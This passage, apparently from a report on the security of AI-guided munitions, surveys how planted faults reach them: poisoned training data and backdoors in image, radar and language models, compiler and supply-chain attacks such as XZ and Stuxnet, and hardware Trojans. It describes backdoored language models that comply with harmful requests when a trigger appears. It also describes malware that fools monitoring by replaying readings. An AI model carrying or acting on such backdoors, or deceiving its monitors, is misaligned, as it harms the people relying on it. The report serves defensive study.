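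In the simplified recogniser, clean images don't change *v*, so adding more of them doesn't undo the effect of the altered ones. This may be why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues similarly suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. They add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

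The same pattern held for other behaviours. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned ones the attack needed.

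Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. ExecutiveGov reports that this works on a model "of any size", which the study didn't test. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get them there. They leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more documents. A backdoor that made a military model omit one depot from its otherwise correct summaries whenever a certain phrase appeared would be more complex than one that produces gibberish.

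The study is even less informative about a munition's recogniser, which learns from images. The number 250 may not apply to images, and image collections are often much smaller than text collections. In a set of 50,000 drone pictures, 250 altered ones would make up 0.5 per cent, which is easier to notice than a few hundred documents among billions of tokens.

### Backdoors in aerial and radar recognition

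A munition's recogniser has to find vehicles in a large scene, not just classify a picture that contains one. In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues (2022) defined four backdoors for object detectors, which do this. The trigger can make the detector report an object that isn't there, change the label of an object near the trigger, change the labels of all objects in the image, or make objects disappear. An enemy could use the disappearance attack to protect his own trucks, or place a trigger beside a civilian truck so that the detector labels it as a military target.

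*BadDet+* (2026), citing tests on traffic signs, reports that triggers added to images digitally often work poorly as physical objects. As with printed patches, this is because the camera's angle and distance keep changing. To deal with this, the researchers behind *DETOUR* (2026) photographed their trigger, an ordinary mug, from several angles and inserted the pictures into training images at many positions and sizes. The paper reports that the mug then activated the backdoor reliably across viewing angles and distances. The same approach should in principle work for a tarpaulin, at least once the munition is close enough to see it clearly.

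*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) describes an attack that blends a trigger into the coarse structure of satellite and aerial images, where people don't notice it. The attack worked on four standard data sets, but the models classified whole scenes or divided them into regions such as fields and roads, and did not search for vehicles.

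Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, attacked six types of network that classify radar images of military vehicles and ships. Their program tries many patterns of altered pixels and keeps those that trigger the backdoor often, change the image little and leave normal accuracy intact. They report that it outperformed five earlier attacks, and they call their work the first on backdoors in this kind of radar recognition. The claim to be first seems doubtful, because Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, had published a defence against such backdoors six months earlier.

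Hou and colleagues explain that triggers are hard to spot in radar images because of speckle, a grain that comes from the way radar echoes combine. Speckle multiplies the brightness of each point instead of adding a fixed amount, so unaltered images vary a great deal, and a faint trigger can be mistaken for speckle.

The trigger in Zeng and colleagues' attack is a change to the pixels of a finished image. An enemy in the field would have to produce the same pattern with real radar echoes, or get into the computer that processes them. Neither this experiment nor the one with overhead images placed a physical trigger in front of an aircraft's sensor, so they show that the models can learn a backdoor, but not that an army could use one in battle.

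### Whether a backdoor survives retraining

Developers usually fine-tune a base model that someone else has trained on general images, rather than training a recogniser from scratch. If the base model has a backdoor, the fine-tuned model may keep it even if all the army's own images are clean.

Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining their American sign network to recognise Swedish signs. They kept the early layers, which pick out shapes, and retrained only the final layers, which assign the categories.

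| Base network | Accuracy on Swedish signs without trigger (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoor | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoor, strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |

The backdoor survived retraining in a weakened form. The trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy by 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for the network without a backdoor. The abstract of *BadNets* gives a drop of 25 per cent, which appears to come from a strengthened version. For that version, Gu and colleagues located the parts of the network that respond to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. This also lowered the accuracy on ordinary signs, so a customer comparing several base models might have chosen a different one.

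After retraining, the trigger caused more mistakes, but the attacker could no longer choose which ones. This might save some of the enemy's trucks, but it would be much less useful for making the munition attack the baker's truck, which requires one particular wrong answer. The result also depends on the early layers staying unchanged. An army that retrains every layer may weaken the backdoor further, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

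In the simplified recogniser, clean images never change *v*, so the backdoor would last for ever. Real networks use the same weights for many patterns, so later training can disturb the weights a backdoor depends on. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the data, but they had too few cases to say why.

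Souly and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a base language model into a safe assistant. In one earlier study they cite, backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived this training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors are more likely to persist in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them through the original training data. So neither an army that buys a base model nor an attacker who has planted a backdoor in it can be sure whether the army's own fine-tuning will remove the backdoor.

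### Reaching military training data

Researchers have repeatedly shown that poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a model, but they have published much less evidence that an enemy can get such data into a military model's training set.

The public internet is the most accessible route for planting faults in training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training collection. The Pravda network did use hostile web material to try to influence chatbots, but that case involved civilian models and propaganda. A general language model that the Pentagon buys may have been trained on the same web pages as any other.

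Planted faults could also come from public image sets. The vehicle images in Zeng and colleagues' experiments come from MSTAR, which DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory developed and made public, according to *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026). An enemy can download MSTAR and study how recognisers learn from it, but to poison somebody's model he would still have to replace the official files or persuade developers to use an altered copy.

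Contractors who label images could do what the accomplice does in the tarpaulin example. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) observes that developers of self-driving cars commonly use outside labelling services, and that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has warned of this threat. *Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, which concerns pedestrian detectors, adds that an attacker could gain access when a model is trained on computers the developer doesn't control. Both papers assume that the attacker has such access and test what he could do with it. Souly and colleagues also say that adversaries could infiltrate contractors, but that the feasibility of doing so is "less well studied".

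An enemy may be able to corrupt battlefield training footage without tampering with any computers or labels. ExecutiveGov mentions a scenario from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an enemy alters how its vehicles look in training images. Suppose an army retrains its recogniser every month on video from its own drones. For several months the enemy puts blue tarpaulins with white crosses on civilian trucks wherever the drones fly. Analysts correctly label these trucks as civilian, and the recogniser learns to associate the tarpaulins with civilian vehicles. The enemy then puts the same tarpaulins on its military trucks, which the recogniser takes for civilian ones. The army's footage of these military trucks would eventually correct the mistake, but perhaps only after they have delivered their loads.

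Attackers can also plant a backdoor through shared training. In federated learning, several sites each train a copy of the model on their own images and send only the changed weights to a central server, which averages them. Secret images stay at each site, so the method might suit allies who don't want to share raw intelligence. But this also means the server can't inspect the images. In the attack that Hou and colleagues consider, one or more compromised sites poison their own images but otherwise follow the normal training procedure, and the averaging gradually spreads the backdoor to every site's model.

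Public reports are a poor guide to how often enemies have tried any of these methods. Armies have reasons to keep such an attack secret, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no incident to report.

### Provenance and filtering

A provenance record shows where each training image came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners recommended in 2025 that organisations verify provenance when they collect data, according to ExecutiveGov. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* points out that signing data protects it only from changes made after signing. The accomplice's altered images would therefore carry a valid signature from the labelling company.

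Provenance records are more useful once someone becomes suspicious. If the army learns that the company employed a saboteur, it can remove all the data he handled and retrain the recogniser. Without the records, it would have to discard the whole collection or keep using a model it can't trust.

Filtering tries to remove poisoned examples before training, and the simplest filter is a person who inspects a random sample. If *k* of *N* images are poisoned and the inspector looks at *n* of them, the chance that he sees at least one poisoned image is about

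1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

If 250 images in a million are poisoned, an inspector who checks 1,000 at random has a 22 per cent chance of drawing at least one. To reach 95 per cent he has to check about 12,000, and he must also recognise the fault when he sees it. He may notice a truck wrongly labelled as a civilian vehicle. However, the lane-detection attack used correctly labelled images without a visible trigger, and the civilian trucks in the battlefield example are also correctly labelled.

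Automatic filters can examine every training example, but they have to catch most of the poisoned ones. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not. To leave only 100, a filter would have to remove 60 per cent of 250 poisoned documents, or 96 per cent of 2,500. These figures come from tests of one harmless behaviour in language models, so they show how the share to be removed rises with the number of poisoned documents rather than what a real filter must achieve.

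A model's behaviour may also expose tampered data. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* describes a test in which one background pixel in each MSTAR image revealed the type of vehicle. The paper's software calculates, roughly speaking, how much information the model draws from each pixel. The vehicle is always in the centre of these images, so a model that depends on a pixel near the edge has probably learned something it shouldn't. The test used images only 32 pixels wide and a very simple kind of poisoning, and a trigger on the vehicle itself would stand out less.

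For federated learning, Hou and colleagues propose a server that compares the weight changes from all sites and reduces or removes the influence of sites whose changes show patterns that don't fit the others. On two radar data sets, they report that triggers succeeded less often than with existing defences and that accuracy on clean images was higher. Older methods often mistake honest sites for attackers because speckle makes the weight changes from honest sites vary widely. The proposal relies on an honest server, and Hou and colleagues designed both the defence and the tests.

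All these checks take time. An army that retrains its recogniser overnight on the previous day's footage can adapt quickly to new camouflage, but its analysts have only hours to notice that many trucks suddenly have the same tarpaulin. Holding new footage back for a month gives them a better chance of spotting the pattern, but during that month the munitions use a recogniser that hasn't been trained on the new camouflage.

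## Faults planted in program code

An attacker who poisons training data can influence the recogniser only through examples, whereas one who alters a single line of the munition's hand-written code can get exactly the effect he wants. He can alter the program while it runs, by exploiting a programmer's mistake, or before delivery, by inserting malicious instructions.

### Altering a running program

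Suppose the munition accepts a radio message that changes its abort time. The programmer reserved 64 bytes of memory for the message but forgot to check its length. If someone sends 72 bytes, the last eight overwrite the neighbouring memory, which holds the eastern limit of the permitted area. This replaces the limit with one the sender chose, and the permitted area may then include the village. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. In some programs, the neighbouring memory also determines which instruction the processor runs next, so an overflow can let the sender take over the whole program.

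The attacker has to find the mistake, get a signal to the munition and pass any check on who sent the message. Even then he alters only one munition, and the change disappears at the next restart unless he also writes it to permanent storage. Developers can prevent this kind of overflow by checking the length of every message, or by using a programming language that does so automatically.

### Routes into the program before delivery

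A saboteur can plant malicious code in software that has no programming mistakes. For example, an added line could shift the position estimate by 400 metres whenever the munition is inside the enemy's borders, and test flights at home would never trigger it. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a product before it reaches the victim, for example through a developer, a library (ready-made code that many programs share), a compiler or an update.

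Malicious code can look like a typing error. In 2003 someone inserted two lines into a copy of the source code of Linux, a widely used operating system. The lines appeared to check whether a user was the administrator, but they had one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so they made the user the administrator. The developers noticed because the copy no longer matched the main version.

Updates are attractive to attackers because customers expect them and install them quickly. In 2020, intruders at the American company SolarWinds replaced a source file with a malicious version while the company's server was building an update, then restored the original. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the altered update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

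### Thompson's compiler argument

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into binary code, which a processor runs. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, used his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) to show in three stages how a compiler could hide a planted fault.

Stage one is a program that prints its own source code. It stores text that represents the rest of the program and prints this text twice, once as data and once as instructions. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and reproduce that too.

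In stage two, a compiler retains information that is no longer in its source code. The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose programmers want it to translate "\v" into a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. They first write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new binary can translate "\v", so they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number then appears nowhere in the source, but every later binary still contains it.

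Stage three uses both tricks for sabotage:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and makes it also accept a password he knows. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. He adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into it.
3. He compiles this version, installs the binary as the official compiler, and deletes both pieces from the source.

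From then on, the binary puts both pieces back whenever it compiles the compiler's clean source. In a weapons factory, the first piece could recognise the munition's area check instead of the login program.

An army's inspectors could then read every line of the munition's program and of the compiler without finding anything wrong. Recompiling both wouldn't help, because they would be using the infected compiler binary. They could examine the binary code directly, but it is much harder to understand, and the tools that display it are also compiled programs that could be infected. Even a mathematical proof that the source code is correct wouldn't rule out the fault unless it also covered the binary. Thompson adds that he could have used another tool or a processor's microcode instead, and that such faults become harder to detect at lower levels.

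He concludes that people can't trust code they "did not totally create" themselves. Taken literally, this would rule out almost all software, since hardly anyone writes their own compiler and operating system. The attack may also fail if programmers thoroughly rewrite the code it targets, because the infected compiler has to recognise that code in order to change it.

*Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi, says Thompson confirmed carrying out the attack inside his own organisation. A colleague in another department reportedly noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. This account is second-hand, but related attacks have spread in public. *Ken Thompson*, a blog post by jpluimers (2016), mentions a 2009 virus that infected the programming tool Delphi, so that programs compiled with Delphi also carried the virus.

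### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler worked out a reply to Thompson in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Let *s* be the source code of the suspect compiler, *A* its binary, and *T* an independent compiler for the same language. The inspectors take these steps:

1. They compile *s* with *T*, which gives a new compiler *B*.
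2. They compile *s* again with *B*, which gives *C*.
3. They compile *s* with *A* and compare the result with *C*.

*B* will differ from *A* because *T* translates the source in its own way. But if *A* has not been tampered with, both are translations of the same source and must behave identically, so the two files in the last step match bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's code, it inserts that code into its own output. *C* lacks the code, so the files differ.

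*T* may be slow or contain unrelated faults, but it must not contain the same trap. Redundant navigation computers need the same kind of independence, but it is easier to obtain here because the inspectors can pick a compiler that the saboteur had no reason to think about. The compilers must also produce the same output each time they compile the same code, which some don't because they insert the date. Wheeler showed that the method works on GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

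A match proves only that the binary corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. The inspectors also need access to it, and an army that buys a munition as a finished product may have no right to see the munition's code, let alone the code of the supplier's compiler.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

A saboteur can also plant a fault by winning the trust of the people who maintain a program. For years, one volunteer had maintained XZ Utils, a free set of data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that he was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a backdoor.

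Most of the XZ backdoor's malicious code was in compressed test files, which reviewers expect to be unreadable. The instruction that extracted it was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository, where volunteers usually look. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ library, so the backdoor would let anyone with the attackers' secret key run commands without logging in. Testers without the key couldn't have triggered it by guessing.

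Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor five weeks later while measuring the speed of database software. Logins on his test machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to the XZ library and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The more than two years of preparation suggest, but don't prove, that a well-funded organisation, perhaps a state, was responsible.

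Freund could investigate because the code was open and he could experiment with it. Few outsiders can do this with a weapon, but weapons engineers do measure timing closely. If a navigation program has to produce an estimate every hundredth of a second, a half-second delay would be obvious on the first test flight. But a planted line that adds 400 metres to a number takes far less than a millionth of a second to run. The XZ backdoor was slow because it did much more, and a simpler fault in a munition might leave no measurable delay.

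### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the clearest known case of planted code damaging a physical process while operators saw normal readings. It attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and security companies discovered it in 2010. Small industrial computers called controllers operated the plant's fast-spinning centrifuges. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a report from the security company Symantec, describes how Stuxnet could spread through removable drives and so reach computers without an internet connection. It used four previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows and carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two companies.

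On each infected computer, Stuxnet searched for the software that engineers used to program the controllers, then checked whether the attached equipment matched the arrangement at Natanz. If it didn't, the destructive code stayed dormant, so Stuxnet infected many thousands of computers elsewhere without damaging the machinery attached to them.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, distinguishes two Stuxnet attacks in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. During the attack, it replayed the recording in a loop to the monitoring system. The later version sped up the rotors by about a third for 15 minutes, and roughly a month later slowed them almost to a standstill before returning them to normal speed. It also hid its code from engineers who inspected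 the controller.

Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges slowly, which made the damage look like ordinary breakdowns. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, so it isn't clear how many of the 1,000 Stuxnet destroyed. Iran's president acknowledged in 2010 that software had caused problems in some centrifuges. Press reports attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed it.

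Replayed readings can be detected because real sensors are noisy and never produce exactly the same 21 seconds of data twice. A simple program could notice the repetition if it ran on a separate computer with its own sensors. The monitoring system at Natanz was not independent in this way, because it received its data through the infected controller.

### What carries over to weapons

Stuxnet reached computers at Natanz that were not connected to the internet. Malicious code could similarly reach a munition that keeps radio silence, through its mission files or a software update. Like Stuxnet, the code could check that it is in the right type of equipment before doing anything. If the munition reports its position to the crew, the code could falsify those reports to show it on course.

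Warships are a closer parallel, since they use industrial controllers for engines and fire suppression. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that, according to Pentagon officials, programme offices may not know which controllers their weapons contain.

Stuxnet's developers had advantages that an attacker on a munition would lack. Their target stayed in one place and ran day and night for years, so the code had time to wear the machines out slowly. Code in a munition would have to work within a single flight of minutes or hours. The controllers at Natanz were commercial products that anyone could buy and study, whereas a munition's software may be secret. Breaking a machine is also easier than making it attack a chosen object. Stuxnet therefore shows that a capable state can plant a precisely targeted fault in isolated equipment, but not that anyone has turned a weapon against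 a new target this way.

### What official testers found

Much of the public evidence about the security of real weapons comes from American auditors and testers. For the 2018 study, GAO reviewed reports of cyber tests on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials, including staff of nine major programmes. It didn't name the weapons.

Nearly all the major programmes tested in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten their missions. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though one test official pointed out that speed matters little when a real opponent has months. Several systems still used the default passwords of their commercial software, which the testers looked up on the internet. One system kept out remote users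 but not people with physical access.

Operators often didn't notice the testers' attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers restarted one system to simulate an attack, its operators didn't suspect anything because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, the intrusion detection software correctly raised the alarm, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it always showed red.

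Repairs were also slow. One programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Another was supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but fully testing one could take months because a faulty update to a missile or aircraft may itself be dangerous.

Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers received design information that an enemy wouldn't have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this information compensated for time limits that an enemy doesn't face. One team had 41 hours with a system. The results may also overstate the danger to weapons in service, since programmes can fix vulnerabilities before delivery.

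These tests reveal little about planted code. The testers looked for the easiest way in, and the reports GAO reviewed didn't cover counterfeit parts. In at least one case, the testers weren't allowed to attack the contractor's network, where a saboteur among the developers would work. A later GAO audit found that cyber security requirements were missing or unclear in the contracts of programmes it reviewed, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*.

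The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gives newer results on how well 12 systems would survive attack, including physical attack. DOT&E judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it had judged only 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) survivable. This may be an improvement, but DOT&E evaluates different systems each year, and if the underlying rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would be judged survivable about 12 per cent of the time by chance.

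DOT&E now recommends cyber assessments of software factories and supply chains, which would address planted code more directly. It examined the supply chain security of a new jamming pod for a naval aircraft, but the result is classified. The Navy tested the LRASM missile, which uses its own sensors to find ships, for cyber vulnerabilities in May 2025 and planned a simulated attack for the end of that year. DOT&E also reported that fairly simple cyber-attacks by radio had caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal year 2023.

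The test office has since shrunk. In June 2026 GAO concluded that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how deeply and widely the office can oversee weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Remaining staff told GAO they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their field. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem.

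### The NGC2 memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army system that gives commanders live data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles. Anduril, a defence company, won a $100 million contract for a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (October 2025) described an internal Army memo about the system. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* dates the memo to 5 September and names its author as Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer.

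The memo found that any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. Mike Stone of Reuters reports that the system also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others had more than 200 vulnerabilities each. These counts don't show how many an intruder could have used. The missing log may be more serious, because an insider could have changed data without leaving a record. Stone also quotes Chiulli as writing that the Army could not "verify that the software itself is secure".

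The companies and the Army replied that the memo was out of date. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary of press reports, says that Palantir denied any vulnerabilities in its own platform and Anduril said the problems had been dealt with. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that most of the problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work. Such quick fixes are plausible for an early prototype, in which missing access controls are easier to add than in a finished system. But the replies come from the people responsible for NGC2, and no published independent test confirms them.

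The Army has since expanded the system through exercises with two divisions, and chose Anduril's software as its foundation after a ten-month evaluation, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Anduril for NGC2's Common Data Baseline*. Officials say in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, and that security teams keep scanning afterwards. Scans are good at finding known types of mistake. They are less likely to find a planted fault that looks like normal code, and a scan of source code cannot find a fault that a compiler adds later.

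### Attacks on drone and targeting software in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine provides several reports of attacks on military software, but the evidence varies in quality.

The earliest case concerns an Android app that a Ukrainian officer wrote to speed up aiming calculations for howitzers. In December 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that it had found a copy containing malicious code, which it attributed to Russian military intelligence. The code could read messages and reveal a phone's rough location. The evidence that the malicious copy existed is good, because CrowdStrike analysed a sample. Its claim about howitzer losses was much weaker. It first suggested that Ukraine had lost 80 per cent of these howitzers, then reduced the figure to between 15 and 20 per cent after the research institute whose data it had used objected. Ukraine's defence ministry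 denied that the app had caused such losses.

The evidence is stronger for Infamous Chisel, malicious software for the Android devices that Ukrainian forces use to plan operations. Ukraine's security service reported it in August 2023, and government agencies from five other countries published a technical analysis that month. The agencies linked it to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. It was built to steal information and keep access to the devices, and the agencies didn't report that it changed any targets.

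The best-known report of an attack on drone firmware, the built-in software that runs a drone, dates from July 2025. The Russian developers of 1001, modified firmware for Chinese DJI drones, said that hackers had broken into the servers that distribute it. The break-in probably happened, because the developers had little reason to invent an embarrassing incident. They played down the possibility that anyone had altered the firmware, and there is no public evidence that a drone received a malicious version.

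According to reports from the same year, Ukraine had put malicious software on its own drones to damage the computers of Russians who captured and reused the drones. The evidence for these reports is even weaker. They rest mainly on Russian social media posts, without a published sample that independent researchers could examine.

Laboratory work shows that such attacks are technically possible. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (2023), Schiller and colleagues found 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones, some of which let them crash a drone in flight. An attacker could trigger 14 of them through the operator's smartphone, but would first have to get control of the phone.

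## Faults built into chips or forced on running hardware

A munition with no planted fault in its code can still attack the wrong place if the chip running that code computes incorrectly. An attacker can alter the chip's circuits before delivery or disturb a sound chip while it is running.

### How a hardware Trojan works

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. Its trigger responds to a chosen condition, and its payload then causes harm. Suppose a custom chip performs the munition's area check, and one wire carries the result as 1 for "inside" or 0 for "outside". A saboteur routes this wire through an extra gate that outputs 1 if either the wire or the trigger is 1. While the trigger is 0, the gate passes on the correct result. When the trigger switches to 1, the chip reports every object, including the baker's truck, as inside the permitted area.

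The trigger might respond to a date, a count of flights or a number in a radio message. If it responds to a single 64-bit number, testers trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

A Trojan can enter a chip at several stages, and *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) lists some of them. An insider at the design company knows what each wire does and can plan a precise effect. Designers buy ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and a seller could hide a Trojan in one without knowing which weapon will contain it. Someone at the factory could alter the masks, the stencils used to print the circuit onto silicon. That person has the complete layout but may have to work out what each part is for. During distribution, a dealer could replace genuine chips with altered ones, though someone would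 have to make those first.

Counterfeit parts differ from Trojans in that their faults are random. A counterfeiter typically takes an old chip from scrap, relabels it and sells it as new or as a higher grade. He wants money and has no control over when the chip fails. A chip with a Trojan may come from the right factory with genuine markings and work perfectly until the trigger arrives.

Manufacturers build test circuits into their chips to find defects, and often keep the commands secret. Like maintenance access in software, these undocumented functions serve a legitimate purpose but can help an intruder who learns the commands.

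### Two laboratory Trojans

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a Trojan that adds no transistors or wires. Manufacturers mix traces of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how each transistor conducts. Using the wrong dopant in a few places can fix a gate's output permanently at 0 or 1.

Becker and colleagues applied this to the published design of the random number generator in an Intel processor, which produces 128-bit numbers for secret keys. Their changes fixed most of the generator's internal bits. If only 32 bits remained unpredictable, for example, an attacker would have to try about 4 billion keys instead of 2¹²⁸, and a computer can do that quickly. The output still passed standard tests of randomness because the generator scrambles its numbers before releasing them. They also chose the fixed bits so that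 the chip would pass its built-in self-test, but they didn't manufacture an altered processor. In a munition, such a Trojan could let an enemy guess the key that protects radio commands.

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) manufactured chips for *A2*, which describes a Trojan that can be as small as a single gate. Its trigger is a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches and leaks charge in between. If each switch adds 1 unit and 50 per cent leaks away before the next, the charge never exceeds 2 units. If the wire switches so fast that only 10 per cent leaks away, the charge climbs towards 10. With a threshold of 8 units, only a long burst of rapid switching would trigger the Trojan.

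An attacker's program can cause such a burst on purpose. The payload then changes the bit that records whether a program has administrator rights. Ordinary benchmark programs didn't set off the trigger. But the attacker must be able to run a program on the chip, or find an input that makes the existing software produce the burst. That would be harder on a munition than on a shared server.

### Finding a Trojan

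Skorobogatov and Woods group Trojan detection methods into three kinds. Inspectors can take a chip apart layer by layer and reconstruct its circuit, but this is slow and expensive and destroys the chip. They can feed it test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, but this misses Trojans that have rare triggers or only leak information. They can also compare its power use, timing or radio emissions with those of a trusted chip. This requires sensitive equipment, and normal differences between chips may hide the effect of one extra gate.

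Imaging has since improved. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants, so an inspector who knows to look for Becker and colleagues' Trojan can see it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared microscope images of four real chips with design files in which they had made 40 small changes. Their software found 37 of the changes, and the three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit cells, few enough for people to check.

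This is good evidence that inspectors can find changes made at the factory if they have the original design file. The method wouldn't expose a Trojan that was already in the file. The newest processors also have much smaller features than any of the four chips.

### The ProASIC3 dispute

The best-known claim of a backdoor in a chip sold for military use concerns the ProASIC3. The American company Actel designed the chip in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe. Microsemi, another American company, later took over Actel. The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a blank grid of gates that customers configure into the circuit they need. The configuration can contain a weapon maker's secrets. Actel advertised that nobody could read the configuration back out because the chip had no circuit for doing so.

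Skorobogatov and Woods sent undocumented commands to the Actel chip through its test port, measured its power use, and found one command that required a 128-bit key. They extracted the key in about a day with their own measuring technique, and estimated that standard equipment would have taken 2,000 years. With the key they could rewrite protected memory and read the configuration, which Actel had claimed could not be read. They reported the same feature in the other Actel products they analysed.

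The researchers described a "deliberately inserted" backdoor in the ProASIC3 chip and warned of a Stuxnet-type attack over a network. But they connected their equipment directly to the chip, so their experiments didn't demonstrate a remote attack. They based their statement that weapons and guidance systems contain the ProASIC3 on internet searches, which don't show what the chip does in any particular weapon.

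Microsemi replied that its engineers had designed no feature to bypass a customer's security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*, whose headline wrongly calls the company Chinese. Microsemi said it disabled an internal test facility in all shipped chips, and that nobody could enter the facility without the customer's passcode. It also said it could not confirm the experiment without the researchers' equipment. According to Computerwoche, the researchers answered that Actel didn't tell customers they had to set a special fuse for the passcode to protect this function, and that their technique could recover the passcode in hours.

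Robert Graham, a security specialist, offered a more innocent reading in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012). Designers commonly buy a ready-made debugging block, and because removing it from the finished chip is expensive, they may lock its dangerous commands with a key instead. He wrote that whether to call this a security feature or a secret backdoor was "open to interpretation". He thought Actel probably knew of the function and regarded it as a debugging aid. Graham later acknowledged a reader's strong objection that, even if the function was innocent, Actel had explicitly advertised that the configuration could not be read.

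Early headlines blamed China. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever blaming China and says Microsemi has since confirmed that the feature is a factory test interface. The same page reproduces an earlier letter to government officials, which stresses that the chip was made in China, says the manufacturer inserted the backdoor, and asks for funding to test more chips. Woods's company was selling the scanning technique, so he and Skorobogatov had an interest in making the discovery look alarming, while Microsemi had an interest in making it look harmless.

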